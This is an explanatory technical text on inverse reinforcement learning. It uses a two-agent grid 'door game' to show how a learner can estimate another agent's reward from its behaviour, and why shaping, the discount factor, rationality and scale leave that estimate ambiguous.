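# Inferring another agent's reward function from its behaviour, and putting it on a common scale

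## The estimation problem and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. The usual reference is a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

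In one form of the problem, two agents share an environment and only one of them, the learning agent or learner, is still in training. The learner can observe the other agent's actions but not its rewards. To give some weight to the other agent's interests, the learner needs an estimate of those rewards in units it can add to its own rewards. Senadeera (2022), in *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, has in mind robots among people, who already have settled beliefs and habits. The robot has to finish its own task while being considerate of a person whose goals it can only infer.

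### A game with a door

The running example comes from *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022). Two agents take turns moving around a grid. The learner earns 10 points for each red pellet it eats and 5 more for clearing them all, and it loses 1 point per move. The other agent has its own pellets to collect but is shut away from them behind a door that only the learner can open. The learner loses 1 point for opening the door, which then stays open. The game ends when the learner has eaten all its red pellets or when the two agents have made 1,000 moves between them.

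The learner gains no points by opening the door. It can win without doing so, and the yellow agent can't do anything for it in return. Most onlookers would probably say that the learner should open it anyway, since losing a point matters little and the yellow agent is otherwise stuck for the whole game. But they would be guessing how much the pellets are worth to the yellow agent, and the learner has no number for that.

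The example is also a favourable case, because Senadeera and colleagues assume that the learner always has a way to finish its own task while helping, or at least not harming, the other agent, even if that way scores a little below the maximum. Where no such way exists, the learner could use a good estimate of the other agent's rewards only to measure how much harm it is doing.

### States, actions and values

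The usual model for a game like this is the Markov decision process. A *state* s is everything about the game that affects what happens next: where both agents stand, which pellets remain, and whether the door is open. An *action* a is a move an agent can make on its turn, such as stepping left. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ after an agent acts. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to an action in a state, here +10 for stepping onto a red pellet. The *discount factor* γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, multiplies a reward t moves away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. A *policy* π is a rule for acting that gives either one action for each state or a probability for each action in that state.

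What an agent needs to know before it moves is how good an action is in the long run, and the *action-value function* Q(s, a) supplies that. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s, here with the best available play from then on. Suppose the learner stands three steps from its last red pellet and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that a step costs a point only if it earns nothing else, which is how Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, score a later version of the game. Stepping towards the pellet means two empty steps and then 15 points, 10 for the pellet and 5 for the win:

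Q(s, towards) = −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 15 = 10.25

If the learner steps away first, it takes four empty steps and gets the same 15 points two moves later, for a return of about 6.40. That is 3.85 less than it would get from this spot without the wasted step.

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest value. Real agents slip, and people slip a good deal, so most estimation methods allow for it with a *softmax policy*:

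π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice probabilities. If the only choices are to step towards the pellet or away from it, a learner with β = 1 steps towards it about 98% of the time. With the same values but β = 0.1, that falls to about 60%.

The yellow agent in the original experiments follows a different rule, called ε-greedy. It takes its preferred action with probability 0.8 and a random one with probability 0.2. A softmax agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than ones that lose a little, whereas an ε-greedy agent is equally likely to make either. Senadeera and colleagues still fit a softmax model to the yellow agent. The mismatch between agent and model is small here, but it is likely to be larger with people.

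### Inverse reinforcement learning in the door game

IRL takes an agent's policy, or a record of what it did, and returns a reward function that accounts for the agent's behaviour. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes the typical input as labelled pairs of observations and actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) adds that IRL methods generally also need information about the environment, either given explicitly as a transition function or learned from a set of trajectories.

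The learner needs to know how much the yellow agent values an open door, so it has to infer the yellow agent's rewards. Copying the yellow agent's policy would be simpler, and is enough for some purposes, but the yellow agent can't open doors, so its policy doesn't show when to open one. In general, according to the survey *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022), recovering a reward function takes more work than imitation because the method has to find a good policy for every reward function it tries, but the result may carry over to a new environment.

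Senadeera and colleagues cut the search down by assuming that each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, events that either happen or don't. The door game has five of them:

- the yellow agent eats one of its pellets
- the learner eats one of its own
- the door opens
- the yellow agent wins
- a step passes

Both agents share this list and differ only in the weight they put on each event. The learner knows its own weights, so inferring the yellow agent's reward function means finding five numbers. The shared list is reasonable for two agents in a small grid, but Senadeera acknowledges that people are likely to have a much larger space of features and preferences than the learner does. If an event that matters to a person is missing from the list, the learner can't give it a weight.

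### What the learner sees

Every time the yellow agent moves, the learner can record

- the state s before the move
- the action a
- the state s′ that follows

It also sees its own rewards as they come in. That is the whole of the evidence. Hidden from it are

- the reward the yellow agent receives, at every step of every game
- the weights that produce those rewards
- the yellow agent's action-value function
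- its policy, apart from the individual actions that the policy happens to produce
- its rate of error, and which of its moves were errors

One yellow move in five is drawn at random, and the record doesn't show which ones.

Even so, this split assumes that the learner can observe a lot. Each agent in the game sees a 5 × 5 window around itself, plus both positions and the status of the door, and the learner's record contains the state as the yellow agent perceived it. In the 2024 conference version of *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues defend this by analogy with robots that share their sensor readings. The analogy is fair for a fleet of robots but much weaker for people, who don't transmit what they see. *Artificial Empathy* makes the related criticism that IRL works from trajectories someone has already prepared, so it suits settings with plenty of data in which it is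 clear who the agent is and what it is doing. Both are clear from the start in this game, where the agent is a yellow triangle on a grid.

### Learners that receive the other agent's rewards

Much of the research on considerate agents skips the estimation problem by giving the learner the other agents' true rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train an agent on a weighted sum of its own reward and its partner's. Writing w for the own-reward weight, the share that goes to the learner's own reward, the agent maximises

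w × (own reward) + (1 − w) × (partner's reward)

An agent with w = 1 is selfish, and one with w = 0.5 counts both players' rewards equally. Most of the tests compare these two settings. The games are based on the stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting together but can each forage for a smaller, safe reward. In one version, hunting together earns each player 2 points, foraging earns 1, and hunting alone earns less than 1. Selfish learners tend to end up foraging. In the simple two-player game, making one player prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

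Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, compare agents' rewards instead of summing them. Each agent loses reward when others are doing better or worse than it is. To make the comparison, every agent can read a smoothed running total of each player's rewards at each step.

Such access can change behaviour completely. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) test agents in Escape Room, a game much like the door game. An agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever, but if enough agents pull at once, everyone standing at the door gets 10. Agents trained only on their own rewards never learn to pull, but they can reach the best possible group score when given one another's true rewards.

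In a simulation, the programmer writes all the reward functions, so passing one agent's reward to another takes a line of code. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this signal rarely exists outside simulations. People can't observe how rewarding an experience is for somebody else, and carmakers have no reason to make their autonomous vehicles report their objectives to a rival's vehicles. A learner that depends on the signal may cooperate well in training, but its success is no evidence that cooperation is possible without the signal.

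Designers of simulated games also tend to fix the units of reward in advance. In the games that Hughes and colleagues use, an apple is worth 1 point to whichever agent eats it. One agent's point is the same size as another's, so points can be added or compared across agents. Rewards inferred from behaviour are not guaranteed to share a unit.

Senadeera and colleagues also describe earlier work by Alamdari and coauthors in which the learner starts with a list of reward functions the other agent might have, and a probability for each. This requires less than full access to the other agent's reward function, but someone still has to draw up the list.

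### Kinds of game

In a cooperative game all the agents receive the same team reward. In a zero-sum game one agent can gain only if the other loses. In a mixed-motive game the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The door game is mildly mixed-motive. The agents go after different pellets, and their interests conflict only over the point that the learner gives up for a door it has no use for. A learner that knows it is in a cooperative game already knows the other agent's reward, because it is the same as its own, and in a two-player zero-sum game it only has to reverse the sign. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly overlap, so the learner can't work out the other agent's reward from its own and inference becomes useful.

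### Fixed and adaptive agents

The yellow agent is an *independent agent*, this literature's term for an agent that pursues its own reward and ignores the learner's. It also has a fixed policy, which the conference version of *EMOTE* defines as one that doesn't change with time, although it may involve chance.

A fixed policy makes estimation much easier, because every recorded move is evidence about the same policy and the learner can pool its observations from the whole of training. But if the yellow agent were also learning, its early moves would reflect inexperience more than preference, and its later ones might be responses to the learner. For example, it might start waiting beside the door because waiting there had worked before. Hughes and colleagues face this problem in their games, where all the agents learn simultaneously, so each agent's environment keeps changing.

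Whether a partner adapts also affects whether an agent gains from being considerate. Peysakhovich and Lerer justify prosocial training partly on selfish grounds, because a partner that learns can switch to hunting, and then both players gain. They note that the agent does better for itself by playing selfishly if the partner doesn't adapt enough. The yellow agent never adapts, so the learner gets nothing back for opening the door.

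People adapt to the machines around them, so treating a person as a fixed policy is a simplification, made to keep the mathematics tractable. Senadeera lists more complex and random behaviour among the problems still to be handled. People are also not independent in the sense above, because they often care about one another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others. Such an agent's behaviour may reflect its concern for others as well as its own reward. If the yellow agent steps out of the learner's path, it may have no use for that square, or it may be making room for the learner.

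### The two questions

In the door game, five weights describe what the other agent values, and its recorded moves narrow them down but don't fully determine them. The *EMOTE* conference paper gives a simple example of this ambiguity, in which an agent that travels from A to B may be drawn to B or may be getting away from A.

And how much is that in the learner's units? Behaviour is no help here, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number leaves its best policy unchanged. Yet the learner needs an answer as soon as it combines the two rewards. Write R for its own reward and R̂ for the inferred one. The composite reward is then

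w R + (1 − w) k R̂

where the scale factor k converts the inferred reward into the learner's units. Suppose the estimate puts the opening of the door at 0.5 for the yellow agent, and the learner weights both agents equally. With k = 1, opening the door brings a composite reward of −0.25, and with k = 10 it brings +2.

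## What an agent's behaviour can reveal about its reward

If the learner could watch the yellow agent indefinitely, it could recover the agent's policy by counting the actions it takes in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the share of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action converges to the probability of that action, provided the agent keeps returning to every state.

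The difficult step is inferring the reward from the policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, no amount of that behaviour will distinguish them. So it helps to know which changes to a reward don't affect what an agent does.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

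Multiplying all of a greedy agent's rewards by a positive number c changes Q to cQ, so the same action still has the highest value. For example, a yellow agent that gets 10 points per pellet and loses 1 per step moves exactly like one that gets 1,000 per pellet and loses 100 per step.

With c = 0 the result is worse, because every action is worth zero and any policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper dealt with this problem, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that the all-zero reward is always a possible solution to an IRL problem. Excluding it by hand doesn't help much, because a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, and 0 for anything else, also fits perfectly and contains no information about pellets. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin.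 That gives an answer, but the choice among the candidates comes from the rule, not from the agent's behaviour.

The next change is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number Φ(s), a potential, to each state and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. Over a run of play s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

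[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The new action values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions available in s shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. If the game can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, or its term will not cancel.

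Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of how a bonus that isn't built this way can fail. An agent loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal, and a designer adds 3 points for each step forwards. The agent now gains 2 points by stepping forwards and loses only 1 by stepping back, so it does best by going back and forth forever. A potential that rises by 3 per step would also take away 3 points for each step back, so each round trip would lose 2 points. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal and it rode in circles around the starting point.

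In the door game, let Φ be 10 whenever the door is open and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The shaped reward gives the yellow agent 9 points when the door opens, then takes away 1 point on every move while the door stays open, or 10 points if that move ends the game. Taken literally, this reward describes an agent that likes the door opening but dislikes it being open, yet that agent would behave exactly like the original yellow agent.

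### A constant on every step

If play goes on for ever, adding the same number c to the reward on every step is as harmless as changing the scale. Every action value rises by c/(1 − γ), and the change is equivalent to potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

But a game that has ended gives no more rewards, so the final state must have a potential of zero while all the others have −c/(1 − γ), and the constant no longer counts as shaping. Over a game of n moves, it adds c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) to the return, which is the same for every policy only if every policy leads to a game of the same length. Suppose an agent can finish in one move for a return of 3 or in four moves for a return of 2, with both returns undiscounted. It should finish in one move. Adding 1 point per move changes the returns to 4 and 6, so the agent should then take four moves.

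In the door game, this can mislead the learner. The yellow agent has no direct way to end the game, so its moves carry almost no information about a constant in its reward. The learner can end the game by eating its own last red pellet. If its estimate of the yellow agent's reward wrongly includes an extra 3 points per move, and it weights the two agents equally with k = 1, each extra move loses it 0.5 through its own reward and gains it 1.5 through the inferred one. The learner would then do best to leave the last pellet uneaten until the 1,000 moves were nearly up.

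Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used, which is the organising idea of Skalse and colleagues' paper. An estimate used only to predict the yellow agent in the same game can be wrong in all these ways and still predict perfectly. The learner needs a more accurate estimate because it will add the estimate to its own reward. Shaping still does little damage. Adding F to the inferred reward R̂ adds a shaping term with potential (1 − w)kΦ to the composite reward, which doesn't change the learner's best policy, provided the learner uses the same discount factor and counts the inferred reward on every move. Scale is much more serious, because doubling R̂ has the same effect as doubling k.

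### Stakes and mistakes

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that never does. Under the softmax model, the frequency of each mistake is evidence of how much worse that action is than the best one. The all-zero reward is also ruled out, since under it the agent would take every action equally often.

It would be natural to hope that mistakes also reveal the scale. They don't, because β and Q enter the softmax formula only as a product. Take two actions worth 2 and 1. The probability of choosing the better one is

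exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

With β = 1, this probability is 73%. If we double the rewards to 4 and 2 and halve β, the exponents are still 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the probability doesn't change.

| Action values | β | β × difference | Chance of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 and 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

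A learner that sees an agent choose the better of two actions 73% of the time can work out that β times the difference in their Q-values is 1, but it can't work out β or the difference separately. A careless agent with a lot at stake could behave the same way as a careful agent with little at stake. Longer games don't help, because multiplying all the rewards by c multiplies every Q by c, and dividing β by c then keeps the choice probabilities the same in every state.

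A wrong guess at β is harmless for many purposes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner that fits a softmax model with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks policies in the right order. Errors in the discount factor γ are far more dangerous. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the softmax model is robust to any error in β but to none in γ. The shaping formula suggests why. If the agent discounts by γ₁ and the learner assumes γ₂, the agent's shaping term differs from the learner's by (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), and Φ can be arbitrarily large.

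The tolerance for errors in β helps with predicting or imitating an agent, but not with adding two rewards together. Adding them requires knowing their relative scale, and a ranking of policies is the same at every scale. It is also easy to assume a value of β without noticing. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, in effect sets β to 1. The rewards it infers are therefore in whatever unit makes β equal 1.

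Even the relative sizes of the inferred rewards depend on the softmax model being right. The yellow agent is ε-greedy: it chooses the better action 80% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Given two actions, it therefore takes the better one 90% of the time, whether they are worth 2 and 1 or 200 and 1. A learner that fits a softmax model will estimate the difference at about 2.2/β in both cases. It will infer that all the yellow agent's decisions matter equally, although the data show only which action the agent prefers in each.

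### The same agent under different dynamics

Suppose now that the softmax model is right and β is known. Cao and colleagues work with a closely related agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which also leads to softmax choices. They can write down every reward function that fits its policy in one environment. Pick any number v(s) for each state, and

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′ and T gives their probabilities

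is a reward under which π is the best policy and v(s) is the long-run value of each state. A count of unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 entries. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 100 free, one per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where again one environment fixes the reward only up to potential shaping, apart from changes on events that never occur under the agent's policy.

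The v terms arise because the learner can't tell immediate reward from future reward by watching an agent in a single environment. The agent may take an action because it likes the action or because it likes where the action leads. To separate the two, the learner has to observe the agent in another environment.

Imagine that the yellow agent had a lever on its side of the closed door, and could either pull it or wait. With the lever working, a pull opens the door, and the difference in value between pulling and waiting is

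[r(pull) − r(wait)] + γ[V(open) − V(closed)]

where V is the long-run value of a state. Let β = 1, and suppose the agent pulls 88% of the time. The log of the odds is about 2, so the whole expression equals 2. Now disconnect the lever. Both actions leave the door closed, the second bracket disappears, and the agent pulls only 27% of the time. The log of the odds is about −1, so r(pull) − r(wait) = −1. Pulling is a nuisance that costs the agent 1 point, and the prospect of an open door must be worth 3.

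Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents have the same reward function but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to an additive constant. It is hard to define what counts as sufficiently different. Roughly, according to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in the same way.

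Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. Each environment gives its own formula for r(s, a), and the two must agree. Setting them equal gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = (1/β)[log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s)]

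The unknowns are the values v₁ and v₂ at each state. If the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, the equations leave only one degree of freedom, the constant. If the rank is lower, more than a constant is undetermined. The test is easy to run when the learner knows the dynamics exactly, but it is unreliable when the dynamics are estimated, because small errors can change the matrix's rank.

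Sometimes an agent's reward can't be fully determined from its behaviour, no matter how many environments it is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A reward that depends only on this variable adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

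The door is close to this case. As long as the learner moves without regard to the yellow agent, nothing the yellow agent does affects when the door opens. If the yellow agent got 5 points for the opening itself, on top of what the pellets behind the door are worth, it would make the same moves as if it got none. This is a problem because "the door opens" is one of the five events whose weights the learner is trying to find. The learner can infer from the yellow agent's moves how much it wants the pellets, and therefore how much it would value an open door as a way to reach them, but not whether it also values the opening itself.

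Rolland and colleagues show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of given features makes it easier to identify, and can even remove the constant if no combination of features is the same in every state and for every action. The constant remains in the door game because its features include "a step passes", which happens on every move.

Observing the agent in a second environment also guards against errors when the dynamics change. The formula for r(s, a) depends on the transition probabilities T, so a candidate reward that fits perfectly under one set of dynamics may mislead under another. The learner's own policy is part of the dynamics the yellow agent faces, so if the learner starts opening doors, it changes the environment in which it made its estimate.

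None of this fixes the unit of reward. In the lever example, if β is halved to 0.5, the same percentages give −2 for pulling and 6 for the open door. The door is worth three times the nuisance of pulling in either case, but the percentages alone don't determine how large that nuisance is. Cao and colleagues' formula depends on β, which they assume the learner knows. They also cite Amin and Singh, who observe a non-randomising agent in several carefully chosen environments and recover its reward up to a constant and a scale. The entropy model seems to recover the scale as well only because β is given at the start.

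### A second agent that responds

So far the observed agent has faced a fixed environment, which describes the door game fairly well while the learner's policy does not change. When two agents respond to each other, an action that is best against one partner may be poor against another. The usual standard of good play then becomes the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A single agent's optimal policies are all worth the same to it, but a game may have several equilibria, and the players may do much better in one than in another.

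Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the *feasible set*, all the reward functions under which the observed play is an equilibrium, without claiming to find the true one. In their stag hunt example, the observer sees both players hunt the stag. This shows that neither player would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts the stag, but it gives no information about the payoffs when the other player goes for hare.

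Two games in the feasible set show how loosely behaviour constrains the reward. In both, hunting the stag together is worth 2 to each player.

- In one, a player who chases hare while the other hunts the stag gets 0, and so does the other player. If both chase hare, each loses 1. Hunting the stag is the best choice whatever the other player does, so the safe equilibrium in which both chase hare, which is the whole point of a stag hunt, has gone.
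- In the other, a player who switches to hare while the partner keeps hunting still gets 2, the partner loses 1, and if both chase hare they lose 10 each. Now it is also an equilibrium for one to hunt and the other to chase hare.

A learner that picked either reward function would reproduce the observed behaviour but badly misjudge what the players would do in new circumstances. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest requiring a reward to fit all the equilibria of the original game. But an observer usually sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

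Players who make softmax mistakes reveal more about their payoffs. For them, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player's choice probabilities are a softmax response to the other's. Freihaut and Ramponi rely on the regularised game having only one such equilibrium. In their example, one player hunts the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, with β at 0.5 and 1 respectively. If the observer assumes that both players have the same payoffs, they can work out that joining a partner in the stag hunt beats chasing hare by about 3 points, and that chasing hare beats hunting alone by about 1. The observer still can't determine the payoffs themselves, because adding a constant to both of a player's options changes neither difference. The differences also depend on the assumed values of β, and would double if both values were halved.

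If the players' payoffs may differ, the observer learns less. Each player's choices then show only what an action is worth on average, given what the other player tends to do, and many payoff tables have the same averages. Observing an agent in several groups narrows the set of possible tables, as Villin and Dimitrakakis prove for agents that share a known β.

### The parallel with utility theory

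Economists know the problem of scale from the theory of choice. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The choices fix these utilities only up to a positive affine change, which replaces each utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero. This changes every gamble's expected utility in the same way, so the gambles stay in the same order. Ng and colleagues call the corresponding change to a reward function "familiar from utility theory".

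Suppose Ana likes flying best and the bus least, and is indifferent between taking the train and tossing a coin for the plane or the bus. Her utilities for the bus, train and plane could be 0, 0.5 and 1, or equally 0, 50 and 100. Her choices fit both scales, but they show that the train's utility is exactly halfway between the other two. Similarly, if the softmax model holds, the yellow agent's moves can show that one thing matters three times as much to it as another.

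Ben makes all the same choices as Ana, but we can't tell from their choices whether he cares about the plane as much as she does, because he would choose the same way if his utilities were multiplied by 100. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility, and it matters in practice whenever somebody adds the two people's utilities together. If one seat is left on the plane and the other person has to take the bus, whether the total is higher with Ana or Ben in the seat depends on the units used for each person's utilities.

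The learner is in this position with the yellow agent, and the factor k in the composite reward is its answer to the question about Ben. Setting β = 1 for everybody in the softmax model would define one unit of reward as the difference that multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7, but this convention would give more weight to people who choose more carefully. If two people have exactly the same stakes, but one has β = 2 and the other has β = 1, the more careful person's inferred rewards come out twice as large, and that person counts for twice as much in the sum.

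## Estimating the reward of an agent whose policy is fixed

Senadeera and colleagues estimate the yellow agent's rewards with cascaded supervised IRL. Klein, Piot and colleagues built this method from two standard machine-learning tasks, classification and regression, in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (2013). Its main advantage is that it doesn't require solving the game again for every candidate reward function.

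A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs usually gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Now let the input be a state and the labels be actions. The classifier scores every action and picks the highest, which is also what a greedy agent does with its action values. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, explain why the scores can stand in for Q. If the agent's own action has the highest score in every state, there is always some reward function for which those scores are exactly the optimal action values. To find it, take the equation that the optimal Q satisfies and solve it for the reward:

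R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′

The argument is sound but very permissive, since it holds for any scores that put the right action on top.

In the door game the procedure has four steps.

1. Record each of the yellow agent's moves, taking s′ to be the state in which it next has to move, after the learner's reply.
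2. Train a network that takes in a state and returns a score for each action. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the scores until the recorded actions become likely.
3. Read the scores as Q and compute Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′) for each recorded move. This uses the state that actually followed in place of the average over all the states that might have.
4. Find the weights on the five events that come closest to these numbers, by least squares.

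Senadeera and colleagues run all this while the learner is playing. The learner updates the classifier after each of its own moves and refits the weights less often.

Klein and colleagues proved that the observed policy is close to optimal for the reward the method returns. They tested the method on a simulated highway and on the mountain car problem, in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. It compared well with the best methods of the time, though it needed heuristics when the only data were the expert's own moves. But a policy can be optimal for a reward function that assigns badly wrong values to events, as a very small game can show.

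### A corridor with three cells

An agent lives in a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 3 contains a pellet, and eating it ends the episode. The agent can go left or right, but going left from cell 1 leaves it in place. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose the classifier assigns a score of 0 to left and 3 to right in cells 1 and 2. It then predicts that the agent goes right about 95% of the time.

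No reward follows the end of the episode, so the move from cell 2 to the pellet gets

3 − 0.9 × 0 = 3

and the step from cell 1 to cell 2 gets

3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3

The agent apparently likes pellets and slightly enjoys walking.

If the score for right is 6 instead of 3, the inferred rewards for the pellet and the step double, to 6 and 0.6. A score of 6 predicts that the agent goes right 99.8% of the time, so it would not fit an agent that does so only 95% of the time. But if the agent never goes left, a wider gap between the scores always fits slightly better, so the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. Stopping training early might therefore give a pellet reward of 3, and running it overnight 6 or more. Piot and colleagues use a different kind of classifier, which requires the agent's action to score higher than the others by a margin that the designer chooses. If the scores just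 meet a margin of 1, the pellet is worth 1 and the step 0.1.

The level of the scores is arbitrary too. Add 5 to both scores in cell 2, so that left has 5 and right has 8. The difference is still 3, and the classifier predicts exactly the same actions. Now the pellet is worth 8, and the step from cell 1 to cell 2 comes to

3 − 0.9 × 8 = −4.2

The estimated reward for walking has changed from slightly positive to strongly negative. The classifier's training doesn't favour either level, because it only compares actions within the same state.

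This is potential shaping, with a potential of −5 in cell 2, and it is mostly harmless to a learner that adds the inferred reward move by move. Step 4 of the procedure causes a problem because it turns a number that belonged to one particular move into the weight on every step anywhere in the game. With weights of 3 for a pellet and 0.3 for a step, pacing up and down the corridor for ever would earn 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, the same as eating the pellet, so a learner that relied on these weights would have no reason to help the agent reach it. With weights of 8 and −4.2, the learner would have reason to help the agent finish as soon as possible.

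With the original scores, a mistaken move to the left gets 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.7, whichever cell it starts from. Steps to the left and right count as the same event, so least squares averages them. If every distinct move counts once, the weight on a step is the mean of 0.3, −2.7 and −2.7, which is −1.7. If moves count as often as they occur, and each episode starts in cell 1, the weight is about 0.03. Senadeera and colleagues fit the weights to a store that holds each distinct transition only once, which would give −1.7 in the corridor. That is a sensible way to stop common moves from swamping rare ones, but here it makes steps look penalised rather than neutral.

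### When the learner's own move changes the state

Using the state that actually followed, instead of an average, causes a problem in the door game even if the classifier's scores are perfect. Suppose an open door is worth 10 to the yellow agent, waiting behind a closed one earns it nothing, and the learner opens the door on one turn in ten. Waiting is then worth about 4.74, because the door will probably open before long. The formula gives two different answers for the same wait:

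- if the door stays closed, 4.74 − 0.9 × 4.74 = 0.47
- if the door opens, 4.74 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.26

Their average, weighted by how often each happens, is zero, which is the right answer for waiting. But "the door opens" is one of the events that need a weight, and least squares can fit the gap between the two answers only by giving that event a weight of about −4.7. The learner would then infer that the yellow agent dislikes the door opening, even though the agent is waiting for it to open.

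Averaging over possible next states before fitting the weights would remove the error, but it requires a model of what the learner itself is likely to do.

### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

So far we have assumed the gap of 3 between the scores. In practice we estimate it from how often the agent makes mistakes, but an ε-greedy agent makes mistakes at the same rate however much is at stake.

With four actions to choose from, the yellow agent's 20% of random moves give each action 5%, so the best action has a probability of 85% and each of the others 5%. The ratio is 17, and the gap that a softmax classifier learns is the log of the odds:

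ln(0.85 / 0.05) = ln 17 ≈ 2.83

The gap is the same in every state where one action is best. Applying the corridor arithmetic to this gap, with the other scores at zero, gives 2.83 for the pellet and 0.28 for the step, whatever the pellet is really worth. If the agent picked at random on only 10% of its moves, the ratio would be 37 and the gap 3.61. The pellet would then seem to be worth about a quarter more, only because the agent picked at random less often.

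Compare a softmax agent with β = 1 in the same corridor, for which the pellet is worth 10 and every other move costs 1. Its true action values are

| | Left | Right | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 6.2 | 8 | 86% |
| Cell 2 | 6.2 | 10 | 98% |

This agent makes fewer wrong turns in cell 2, where each one loses it 3.8, than in cell 1, where each one loses it 1.8. An observer who knew the agent chose this way could infer both losses from its choices.

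*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is consistent with the softmax model for some reward function. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent's mistakes depend on the stakes. If they don't, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the agent's.

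A short list of events makes the assumption easier to test. In the corridor, a softmax agent's log-odds in cell 2 are 1.9/0.9, or about 2.1, times its log-odds in cell 1, whatever the values of a pellet and a step. An agent with the same log-odds in both cells can't be a softmax agent that cares only about pellets and steps. Either it makes its mistakes at random or the list is missing something. The same check is possible in the door game but would take many more observations.

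### Structured classification

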